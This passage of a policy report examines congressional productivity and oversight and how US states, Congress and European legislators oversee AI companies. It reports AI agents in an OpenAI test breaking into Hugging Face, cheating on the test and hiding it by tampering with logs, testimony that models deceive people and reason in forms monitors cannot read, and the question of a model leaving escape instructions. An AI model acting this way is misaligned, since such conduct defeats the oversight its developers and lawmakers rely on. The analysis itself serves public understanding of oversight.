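Binder's measure could shift with the press even if Congress didn't change. If the newspaper in the first example ran fewer editorials and no longer covered five issues that Congress had settled, the score would rise from 40 to 53 percent. It would fall to 20 percent if Congress had settled none of the five. Comparisons across decades in which newspapers declined therefore need some caution. Mayhew's counts have a similar weakness, since he relied on newspapers too.

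### Most laws still have support from both parties

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee found that most new laws don't pass on party-line votes, even though the parties in Congress vote together much less than they did in the 1970s. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) extends the figures to 2024. Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law had 77 votes in the Senate and the support of 78 percent of the House. The important laws on Mayhew's list had almost as much support, with 77 percent of the Senate and 70 percent of the House.

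Curry and Lee also listed 312 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2024, using leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities. Congress passed laws on 152 of them. Only 14 percent of those cases were what Curry and Lee call a steamroll, in which the majority passed what it wanted over strong opposition and without significant concessions. More than half the time, the majority started with a partisan proposal and then backed down on the most contentious parts.

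This is strong evidence that laws need support from both parties, but much weaker evidence against gridlock. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so those without minority support usually fail and never enter the average. A Congress that passed only one law a year, unanimously, would have a perfect record by this measure. The other 160 priorities, just over half of the total, are better evidence about gridlock because majorities got no law on them. Curry and Lee's earlier data, which end in 2016, show this failure rate rising over time.

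The House figures are harder to dismiss because a House majority can pass a bill without the minority party's votes. But House leaders know the Senate has to pass the bill too, and may write it with that in mind.

Curry and Lee describe two ways the parties reach agreement. They can enlarge a bill until both sides get something. In March 2020 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, proposed $1 trillion of Covid relief, Democrats added their own priorities, and Congress passed a $2.2 trillion law the same month. They can also leave out whatever divides them. After President Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, a group of senators negotiated for over a year to fix the 1887 law on counting electoral votes. They succeeded partly by keeping other election reforms out of the talks.

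All seven steamrolls since 2009 happened under unified government, and six used special procedures that avoid a filibuster. Laws passed this way can be short-lived. In 2022 Democrats created tax credits for green energy on a party-line vote, and three years later Republicans passed a law on another party-line vote to end or phase out many of them.

### Fewer and longer laws

Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the mid-20th century, but their total page count is at least as high because leaders now combine many measures into a few very large bills. According to Curry and Lee, the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22 each set a record for the total volume of law.

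Output since then seems lower. The figures for 2024 come from the National Archives' *118th Congress*, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from its lists for the current Congress, *119th Congress* and *Public Laws*.

| Session | Laws | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 240 | 3,236 |
| 2025 | 72 | 2,008 |
| 2026, to November 23 | 77 | 1,126 |

The current Congress has passed 149 laws so far, compared with 274 in the whole of the previous one. The gap will probably narrow, since Congress often finishes a lot of work in its last weeks. Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025) reported that the *Washington Post* had counted only 38 bills passed that year as of December, a modern low for a new president's first year. The official total for the session reached 72 because the president signed more of its bills over the following month.

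The number of laws and the number of pages are both poor guides to importance. Three spending laws and a housing law take up 912 of the 1,126 pages for 2026. The other 73 laws average about three pages, and many of them name a monument or transfer a piece of land. But a law that extended the government's foreign surveillance powers is only one page long.

How productive the Congress of 2023–24 was depends on the measure. It passed the fewest bills in decades, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). Craig Volden, co-director of the Center for Effective Lawmaking, also counted about 200 bills that leaders had put inside larger packages in 2024. In the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, he judged it "nearly on par" with the previous Congress. But The Fulcrum reports that the political scientist Dmitrii Lebedev found it passed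 fewer major laws than any other modern Congress. Lebedev's finding is more worrying, because a package can contain dozens of small bills without settling a large issue.

Budget deadlines are easier to judge because the dates are fixed. The 2026 budget year began on October 1, 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days that autumn. Public Discourse noted that in early 2026 Congress had still passed only six of the twelve spending bills. The one for the Department of Homeland Security became law on April 30, seven months late. Congress did better for 2027, passing temporary funding a month before the deadline, but by November 23 no full-year spending bill had become law.

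These delays weaken oversight as well as lawmaking, because an agency running on temporary funding has less need to justify its plans to the committees that set its budget.

### Why newspaper readers see so much conflict

Newspaper readers may still underestimate how much Congress does. Curry, Lee and Oldham (2024), in *On the Congress Beat*, studied news coverage of Covid relief, which they chose because Congress acted quickly and almost entirely with support from both parties. Oldham gives the results in a podcast, *How Does Media Affect Our Perceptions of Congress?* (2024). Between February 2020 and March 2021, over half of the articles in major newspapers focused on conflict and stalemate, and about a third on progress. On the evening news of the three main broadcast networks, about 35 percent of stories focused on conflict and 45 percent on progress.

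Conflict sells newspapers, but Curry, Lee and Oldham think newspapers also report so much of it because they assign reporters to cover Congress full time. These reporters publish articles nearly every day, and Congress spends more days disagreeing than agreeing. If a bill takes 90 days of argument and 10 days of agreement, a newspaper that publishes one article a day will publish 90 about the argument, even if its reporter has no preference for conflict. The networks have no such routine, and their coverage dropped sharply during the stalemate of mid-2020.

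This explains the difference between newspapers and television well, although it comes from one unusual subject. The newspapers weren't necessarily wrong to report the stalemate, since people waiting for more relief that summer had good reason to want to know that Congress was stuck.

The same process could inflate Binder's gridlock score. Editorial writers have many more chances to mention an issue that stays unsettled for a year than one that Congress settles in a week. Exaggerated reports of gridlock could also help cause gridlock, since Jacob, Lee and Gratton found that moderates who thought an issue was gridlocked became more willing to vote for extreme candidates.

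### Oversight rises and falls with party control

Mayhew found that party control made little difference to the biggest investigations, but later research mostly disagrees. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, cite research covering 1898 to 2014 that found House committees investigated more aggressively when the president came from the other party. Both results could be right, because Mayhew counted only investigations that stayed in the news for weeks, and any majority might find it hard to ignore a scandal of that size.

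Reynolds and Maehr also did their own count of House hearings on the executive and of letters of inquiry from 2019 to 2022. Democrats controlled the House throughout, while the presidency passed from Trump to Joe Biden, a Democrat. Hearings fell from 405 in the first two years to 323 in the next two. Letters fell by about two-thirds, although the pandemic had probably made the earlier number unusually high.

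The Lugar Center, a nonprofit that has classified nearly 20,000 hearings since 2009, grades each committee against its own past. Its grades for 2019–20 allow an even better comparison, because both chambers had the same president and events. In the Democratic House, nine committees got an A and one got an F, while in the Republican Senate, one got an A and seven got an F. Democrats were also lenient with their own president. In the first half of 2021, when they controlled both chambers, 19 of 34 committees got an F, according to the Lugar Center's *New Congressional Report Card*.

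The swings are largest in the House's main investigative committee. The table uses the Lugar Center's count of its investigative hearings.

| Congress | Party control | Investigative hearings |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Unified | 12 |
| 2011–12 | Divided | 17 |
| 2013–14 | Divided | 41 |
| 2015–16 | Divided | 39 |
| 2017–18 | Unified | 20 |
| 2019–20 | Divided | 45 |
| 2021–22 | Unified | 3 |

The committee held an average of about 36 investigative hearings under divided government and 12 under unified government. The last count in the unified average may be incomplete, but excluding it raises that average only to 16. A parliament whose majority supports the government is always under unified government, so it may do little oversight unless the opposition has its own powers to investigate.

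Unified government returned in 2025. The Fulcrum criticizes Congress for letting President Trump fire inspectors general, the internal watchdogs whose reports committees often use. Committees then lose a source of information as well as the will to ask for it.

### Fewer hearings in some committees

Party control can't explain a longer decline in hearings by some House committees, because government was divided in both 2007–08 and 2023–24. Hearings by the Appropriations subcommittees, which examine agencies' budgets, fell from 402 in the first period to 132 in the second. Hearings by the full Armed Services Committee fell from 62 to 27, and by the Education Committee from 45 to 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* (2025).

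Starting in 2007 exaggerates the decline, because the Congress that began that year was unusually busy. The Armed Services Committee held only 11 hearings in 2001–02, and the Agriculture Committee shows no clear trend. But the choice of starting year doesn't easily explain the drop in Appropriations, whose subcommittees held more than 300 hearings in every Congress from 2005 to 2010 and have held no more than 212 in any Congress since. For Congress as a whole, Reynolds and Maehr cite more reassuring research finding that the number of hearings not tied to a particular bill has stayed roughly constant since the 1980s.

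Data on the quality of hearings are much harder to find. Reynolds and Maehr report that members criticise presidents of the other party in hearings more than they used to, but confrontational hearings also attract more attention and better attendance. Hearings under unified government may be rarer but more informative. Officials from federal agencies made up 51 percent of witnesses at House oversight hearings in 2021–22, under unified government, compared with 43 percent in 2019–20, under divided government, when several senior officials refused to appear.

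Reynolds and Maehr also cite a finding that committees hold more hearings on average when the other party has the presidency, but that this effect disappears in committees with few staff. POGO, a group that campaigns for better oversight of government, names a lack of experienced investigators as one reason many inquiries fail.

### What this means for overseeing AI

Curry and Lee's evidence suggests that party conflict alone won't stop Congress from legislating on AI if both parties agree there is a problem. The result might be a few pages inside a spending or defence bill, which a count of AI laws could easily miss. A law with support from both parties would probably last longer than one passed by a single party.

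But a lasting law is less useful when the technology changes every few months. The senators who fixed the electoral count law needed over a year, even though the subject had hardly changed since 1887. An AI bill that took as long could be out of date before it passed. Congress can reduce this problem by letting an agency set and update the detailed rules, but then it has to oversee the agency.

Congress acted within weeks on Covid, when everyone could see the emergency. But overseeing AI partly means finding problems that only the company building it knows about, and being able to pass emergency laws doesn't help with that.

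Congress will probably increase its oversight of the executive in 2027 because Democrats won it back in the November 2026 midterms. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of* (2026) predicts little major legislation and many investigations. ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026) quotes the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee as saying "Lawyer up." Some investigations could cover how federal agencies use AI, but they would compete for staff with the investigations NPR expects, including those into the Iran war and President Trump's business interests.

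It is less clear whether inquiries into AI companies follow the same cycle, since Reynolds and Maehr counted only oversight of the federal government. Members have less reason to protect a company than a president of their own party, unless the company and the president are close allies. *Corporate Client Risks Rise With Increased Congressional Probes* (Ackley) describes a report that found that Congress is using its investigative powers more on private companies, and that most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas without consulting the minority. One determined chair with good staff could therefore learn a lot about an AI company, even in a Congress that passes no law on AI.

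## How have legislatures overseen AI companies since 2025?

Since 2025 the US Congress has questioned AI companies but passed almost no laws that bind them, while California, New York and Illinois have made the largest developers report on the dangers of their models. Congress's record so far gives little support to the third link in the feared loop, the claim that bad political information weakens the oversight of AI. Members of Congress have often known what the problem was, and their bills have stalled mostly for other reasons, such as who controls the agenda and whether federal rules should replace state ones.

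### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Opponents couldn't filibuster a budget bill, and the moratorium's supporters in the Senate tied it to federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd Rule. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. A compromise for a five-year moratorium had just collapsed, and some senators who favoured a moratorium, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear they would lose. But senators did have information from people whose identities they didn't need to verify, because 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress to oppose the moratorium. The governors were also defending their own powers, so the vote is better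 evidence that states can lobby Congress than that Congress wanted strict oversight of AI.

Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws (override them with federal rules), as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Since then, most attempts at preemption have come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three of them, none of which is a statute.

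On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. His executive order also withholds some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

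The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this. EPIC is probably right about the executive order, since an instruction to federal officials can't cancel a state law by itself. But lawsuits and lost funding can still make a state back down. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it, before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

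Colorado had postponed its original law before the lawsuits, and its governor had doubts about it from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason the state changed it. Federal pressure, industry objections and the state's own doubts all favored the change, and it's hard to say how much each mattered.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a draft that would have blocked state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

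Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the new bill's requirements for developers would include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

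In November 2026 Trahan proposed to make the federal rules a floor instead. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, a state could then require them within three days, which a ceiling would prevent, but federal law would override a state rule that allowed 30 days. A state law that required faster reports but no audits would be harder to compare with the federal law, and somebody would have to decide whether it was stronger or weaker.

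Members know roughly what the state laws require, so this dispute is about who should write the rules rather than missing information. Lobbying may matter too, since AI companies generally want one national standard and now spend heavily on elections. But a member who sincerely wants a single standard will vote the same way as one who is doing the industry a favour, so the votes alone can't show how much influence companies have.

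### One law and a queue of bills

As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It doesn't deal with how developers build or test their models. The tracker covers selected bills, so it may miss AI provisions inside a large defence or spending bill.

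Two other bills had each passed one chamber. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures, including a requirement that chatbots tell minors they aren't talking to a person. Congress seems more willing to act on AI when a harm has obvious victims, such as a child whose parents can see what a chatbot said. When a model deceives its testers, the developer may be the only one who knows.

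Bills on the safety of the most capable models have moved more slowly. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Their letter, quoted in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), says that committees have approved dozens of bipartisan bills. The House passed an AI-related bill the same day, but it concerned who pays for data centres' electricity.

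Party control of the agenda explains this delay better than Stone's model of obstruction does, because the majority's leaders decide which bills get a vote in the House, and the minority can't filibuster there. Obstruction may still have contributed indirectly, if the leaders held back bills they expected the Senate to block.

Poor political information could still have had an indirect effect. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. Leaders have less reason to hurry if they don't expect voters to punish them for waiting. Voters may have paid little attention because the news contained little about AI bills, or because they cared more about other things. Nobody seems to have tested which is true.

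Congress's reluctance is also older than the spread of AI-written mail and chatbots, though AI may have made it worse since. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed over the years. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little in response.

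### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

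OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon spoke to legislators in private. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026) reported that he was due to meet Senator Mark Warner within days. Altman also admitted that the incident might have affected other systems, according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

On August 10, Greg Casar and other House Democrats wrote to AI companies and to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The Democrats asked Johnson for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. As members of the minority, they couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves.

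Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman urged Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring the government to approve models. Johnson called the meeting very productive and said he favoured a "light touch". Altman's lobbying may have influenced him, or he may have already held this view, since his party and president already wanted light regulation.

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, had more power to act, and in September he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also wanted internal communications about what its leaders knew and decided. He accused OpenAI of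 leaving important details out of its own report and of giving outside investigators too little access. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That was quick compared with the inquiry into the border agents' Facebook group, which took more than two years to produce a report. The hearing took place under unified government, when the Democrats lacked the control they needed to hold one themselves. Reynolds and Maehr found that committees go easier on a president of their own party, but this hearing suggests that the pattern may not extend to companies, or at least not to every chair.

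Altman declined an invitation to testify, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Investigators value subpoenas because witnesses can refuse invitations. The senators heard instead from people at METR, the evaluation company Apollo Research, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, a cybersecurity firm and a law school. This list was very different from the one Leach studied, in which the technology industry was the largest group. The senators heard from well-informed critics of OpenAI but from nobody who could say what the company's leaders had known.

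Some of the testimony was technical. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in such a form the year before. He knew of no reliable way to monitor it.

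The senators disagreed most about China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that stricter American rules would let China get ahead. Gallego doubted that China's government, which heavily restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. None of them disputed what had happened at Hugging Face, so a specialist on Chinese policy might have helped them more than another AI researcher.

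### A kill switch that may not cover the break-in

The fastest response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

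Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Those that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if they ignored an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty could exceed that revenue.

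But the bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which a developer deliberately looks for dangerous behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in such a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The revenue rule may also exclude new systems, because they earned nothing in the previous year, unless a new version counts as the same system as the old one.

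The exclusion for testing could be a mistake by sponsors who wrote the bill quickly or lacked technical advice. Or it could be deliberate, because companies might test less if every alarming result counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion that covered what happens inside the test, but not damage to somebody else's computers, would avoid both problems.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. He has since become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help the bill even if it doesn't pass by then.

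Others want much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. When proposals differ this much, Congress can fail to pass any of them even if every member understands the danger.

Democrats will hold both chambers from January, so the members who could only write letters in August will be able to issue subpoenas. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law will have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Supporters of stricter rules would need many Republican votes to override it.

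### The government's secret tests

The executive branch has a way of checking AI models that Congress didn't design. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

The Trump administration may in practice have created a licensing system for AI models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

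Legislators need to know how officials make these major decisions about what the public may use. Officials may have found a serious danger in Anthropic's models, or they may have treated one company more harshly than another. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

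Executive secrecy is the obvious cause of this gap. Some of it may be justified, since a public account of how a model assists hacking could help hackers. But the government can brief committees in private, and it can publish its testing rules without publishing the results. Restoring local newspapers or cleaning up constituents' mail would make no difference, because only the government has the records.

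Secrecy and party control are harder to separate. A committee can subpoena a department's records, but a majority from the president's own party has less reason to do so. If Democratic committees demand the framework's records in 2027 and get them, party control will have been the main obstacle. If the administration instead refuses and fights the demand in court, secrecy will have been a separate obstacle.

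Congress could also write the tests into law and assign them to an independent agency, but the Supreme Court made that harder on June 29, 2026. It overruled a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees the ruling as part of a wider move to let the public see who is responsible for decisions. The public would know whom to blame for a bad decision on AI, but an agency head who found a danger the president wanted to ignore would have less protection from dismissal, so Congress would have to do more of the checking itself.

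### State laws that make companies report

Senator Andy Kim, the top Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried at the hearing that companies may never disclose many incidents. Congress heard about the Hugging Face incident partly because there was a victim outside OpenAI. If agents deceive a developer only on the developer's own computers, nobody outside the company may notice. Three states now have laws that address this problem.

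California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties and must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

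New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for any state.

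| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws, and California's yearly summary of incidents for its legislature |
| 2028 | Illinois's yearly independent audits |

These laws give a legislature facts that don't pass through the news or the mail. Suppose an AI model tampers with the system that monitors it. Without a reporting law, a legislator would learn of it only if an employee spoke out, a reporter found the story and the legislator believed it. Under SB 53, the company has to tell the emergency office, which includes the incident in its summary for legislators. Nobody can fake such a report by sending 20,000 emails, because the state knows which company filed it. If a developer fails to report, the state can enforce the law against it.

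Legislators still won't learn everything from the reports. California's yearly summary leaves out company names, and the public can't request the underlying reports. Legislators may not hear about an incident from early 2026 for nearly a year, by which time the company may have replaced the model. A committee that wanted to act sooner would have to ask the emergency office for details.

SB 53's definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't happen in an evaluation designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's test was about hacking, not deception, so the agents' attempts to hide their cheating might count as an incident, though a company's lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

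The computing threshold may also soon become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall below it.

These states may have succeeded where Congress didn't for several reasons. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three, so the bills faced neither divided government nor a filibuster. Expertise probably helped in California. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed several of their recommendations, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

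Lobbying seems to have affected the strength of the laws more than their passage. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from an earlier version of SB 53. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor got the maximum reduced to $1 million after technology companies objected. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The fines alone give companies little reason to comply, though they may do so anyway to protect their reputations.

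### Scrutiny in Brussels and London

Outside the United States, legislators also depend on what developers must disclose. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice explains how they can meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversaw the drafting of the code with independent experts, and AI companies commented on the drafts.

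In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission about the latest draft of the act's code of practice. The draft would have made assessing some risks voluntary for developers, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The members said it was "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow a law this way after Parliament had passed it, the *Financial Times* reported. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society, but the list of risks they must always assess is shorter and includes help with chemical weapons and loss of control over a model.

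The members understood a long technical document well enough to notice what it left out. They had negotiated the act, which probably helped, so this is some evidence that expertise matters. But civil society groups were making the same complaint, so the members' letter may not have caused the changes. Parliament also can't make a developer hand over its test results. It has to rely on the Commission, which has that power under the act.

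British legislators had even less to base their oversight on. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to publish information about how they test their most capable models for danger. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, which it published weeks later. That August, *TIME* reported that 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking the promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

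A campaign group called PauseAI had organised the letter, so this was fire-alarm oversight. The alarm was accurate about the delay, which anyone could check against the release date. The legislators could only embarrass the company, because the promise was voluntary and no law set a deadline. They lacked a legal power that California's legislature has since given its own state. Poor information doesn't explain their limited influence, and neither does party control, given that members of several parties signed.

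These cases suggest that reporting duties matter as much in a parliamentary system as in the American one, even though the politics are very different. But the cases aren't a fair sample of either parliament's work.

### What a developer's report can leave out

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete report. METR showed this in its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report, the company's account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low.

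METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the published report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only that report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of it. Better journalism probably wouldn't have corrected that view, because reporters had the same published report.

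Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as that they might have shown attackers how to get around its monitoring. It also chose to show them to an outside reviewer who could criticise it, which a company with something to hide would be less likely to do. But the reviewer needed Anthropic's consent to see them. Hawley complained that investigators had too little access at OpenAI, and no federal law would have required OpenAI to give them more.

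Illinois's audits should help, because they will happen even if a company dislikes its auditor. How much they help will depend on who the auditors are and what information they can see. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and few people outside the AI companies know enough to do the work well. Legislative staff, already short of time and expertise, would struggle to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

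Legislators can also seek the information that companies withhold from the public. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A committee can then ask for a particular document that it knows exists, which is much easier than guessing what a company might have. A court is also more likely to enforce a subpoena that specifies the document.

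## Does weak oversight of AI make political information worse in turn?

Weak oversight of AI creates a feedback loop only if it lets AI do more damage to what voters and legislators learn about politics, and that damage weakens oversight further. Letting AI companies withhold test results from legislators weakens oversight, but doesn't by itself make political information worse. Information could get worse if campaigns don't have to disclose AI-made content, if AI companies spend money to elect legislators who won't regulate them, or if AI search tools take income from news publishers. The evidence is strongest for the loss of publishers' income, but nobody has shown that the damage is large enough to sustain the loop.

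### Rules on AI-made campaign content

Gueorguieva and colleagues report that 26 US states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 to ban deceptive AI-made election content or require a label on it. Nearly all the labelling laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Under most of them, a campaign could publish a deceptive video in April and leave it unlabelled until the summer. Congress has passed no such law, though in October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed that altered or simulated recordings of candidates carry a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol.

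The state laws are also hard to enforce. No enforcement case has settled which uses of AI they cover, and election boards often lack the technical staff to find violations. Spending reports don't help much, because a campaign can list AI software together with its other tools, and free tools involve no spending to report.

To test whether weak oversight makes political information worse, we need to know whether laws change what candidates do. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked whether candidates used less AI-made content once their state had a law, compared with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Overall, they found no difference. Candidates for federal office used slightly less, but candidates for state office showed no clear change, and there were too few local candidates to tell. The researchers warn against treating the federal result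 as an effect of the laws. It could be chance, since they made several comparisons and one of them will fairly often look significant even if the laws had no effect.

The laws may have failed, or they may have had an effect the study didn't measure. The study's software counted all AI-made content, most of which no law forbids, so a law that stopped every deceptive video could leave the total almost unchanged. A better test would count only deceptive content and ask voters what they believed afterwards. Labels might not protect voters much anyway, since labelling AI-written messages didn't make them less persuasive in the research.

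### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors can also try to choose their overseers, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

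Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network spent $37.6 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

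Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, had spent $23.3 million in 14 races before the election, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent organisation on the condition that none of it went to elections, while Anthropic's chief executive and other employees gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs. Critics quoted by Citation Needed suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would also help its business.

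The table shows Sataua's figures for five prominent races.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
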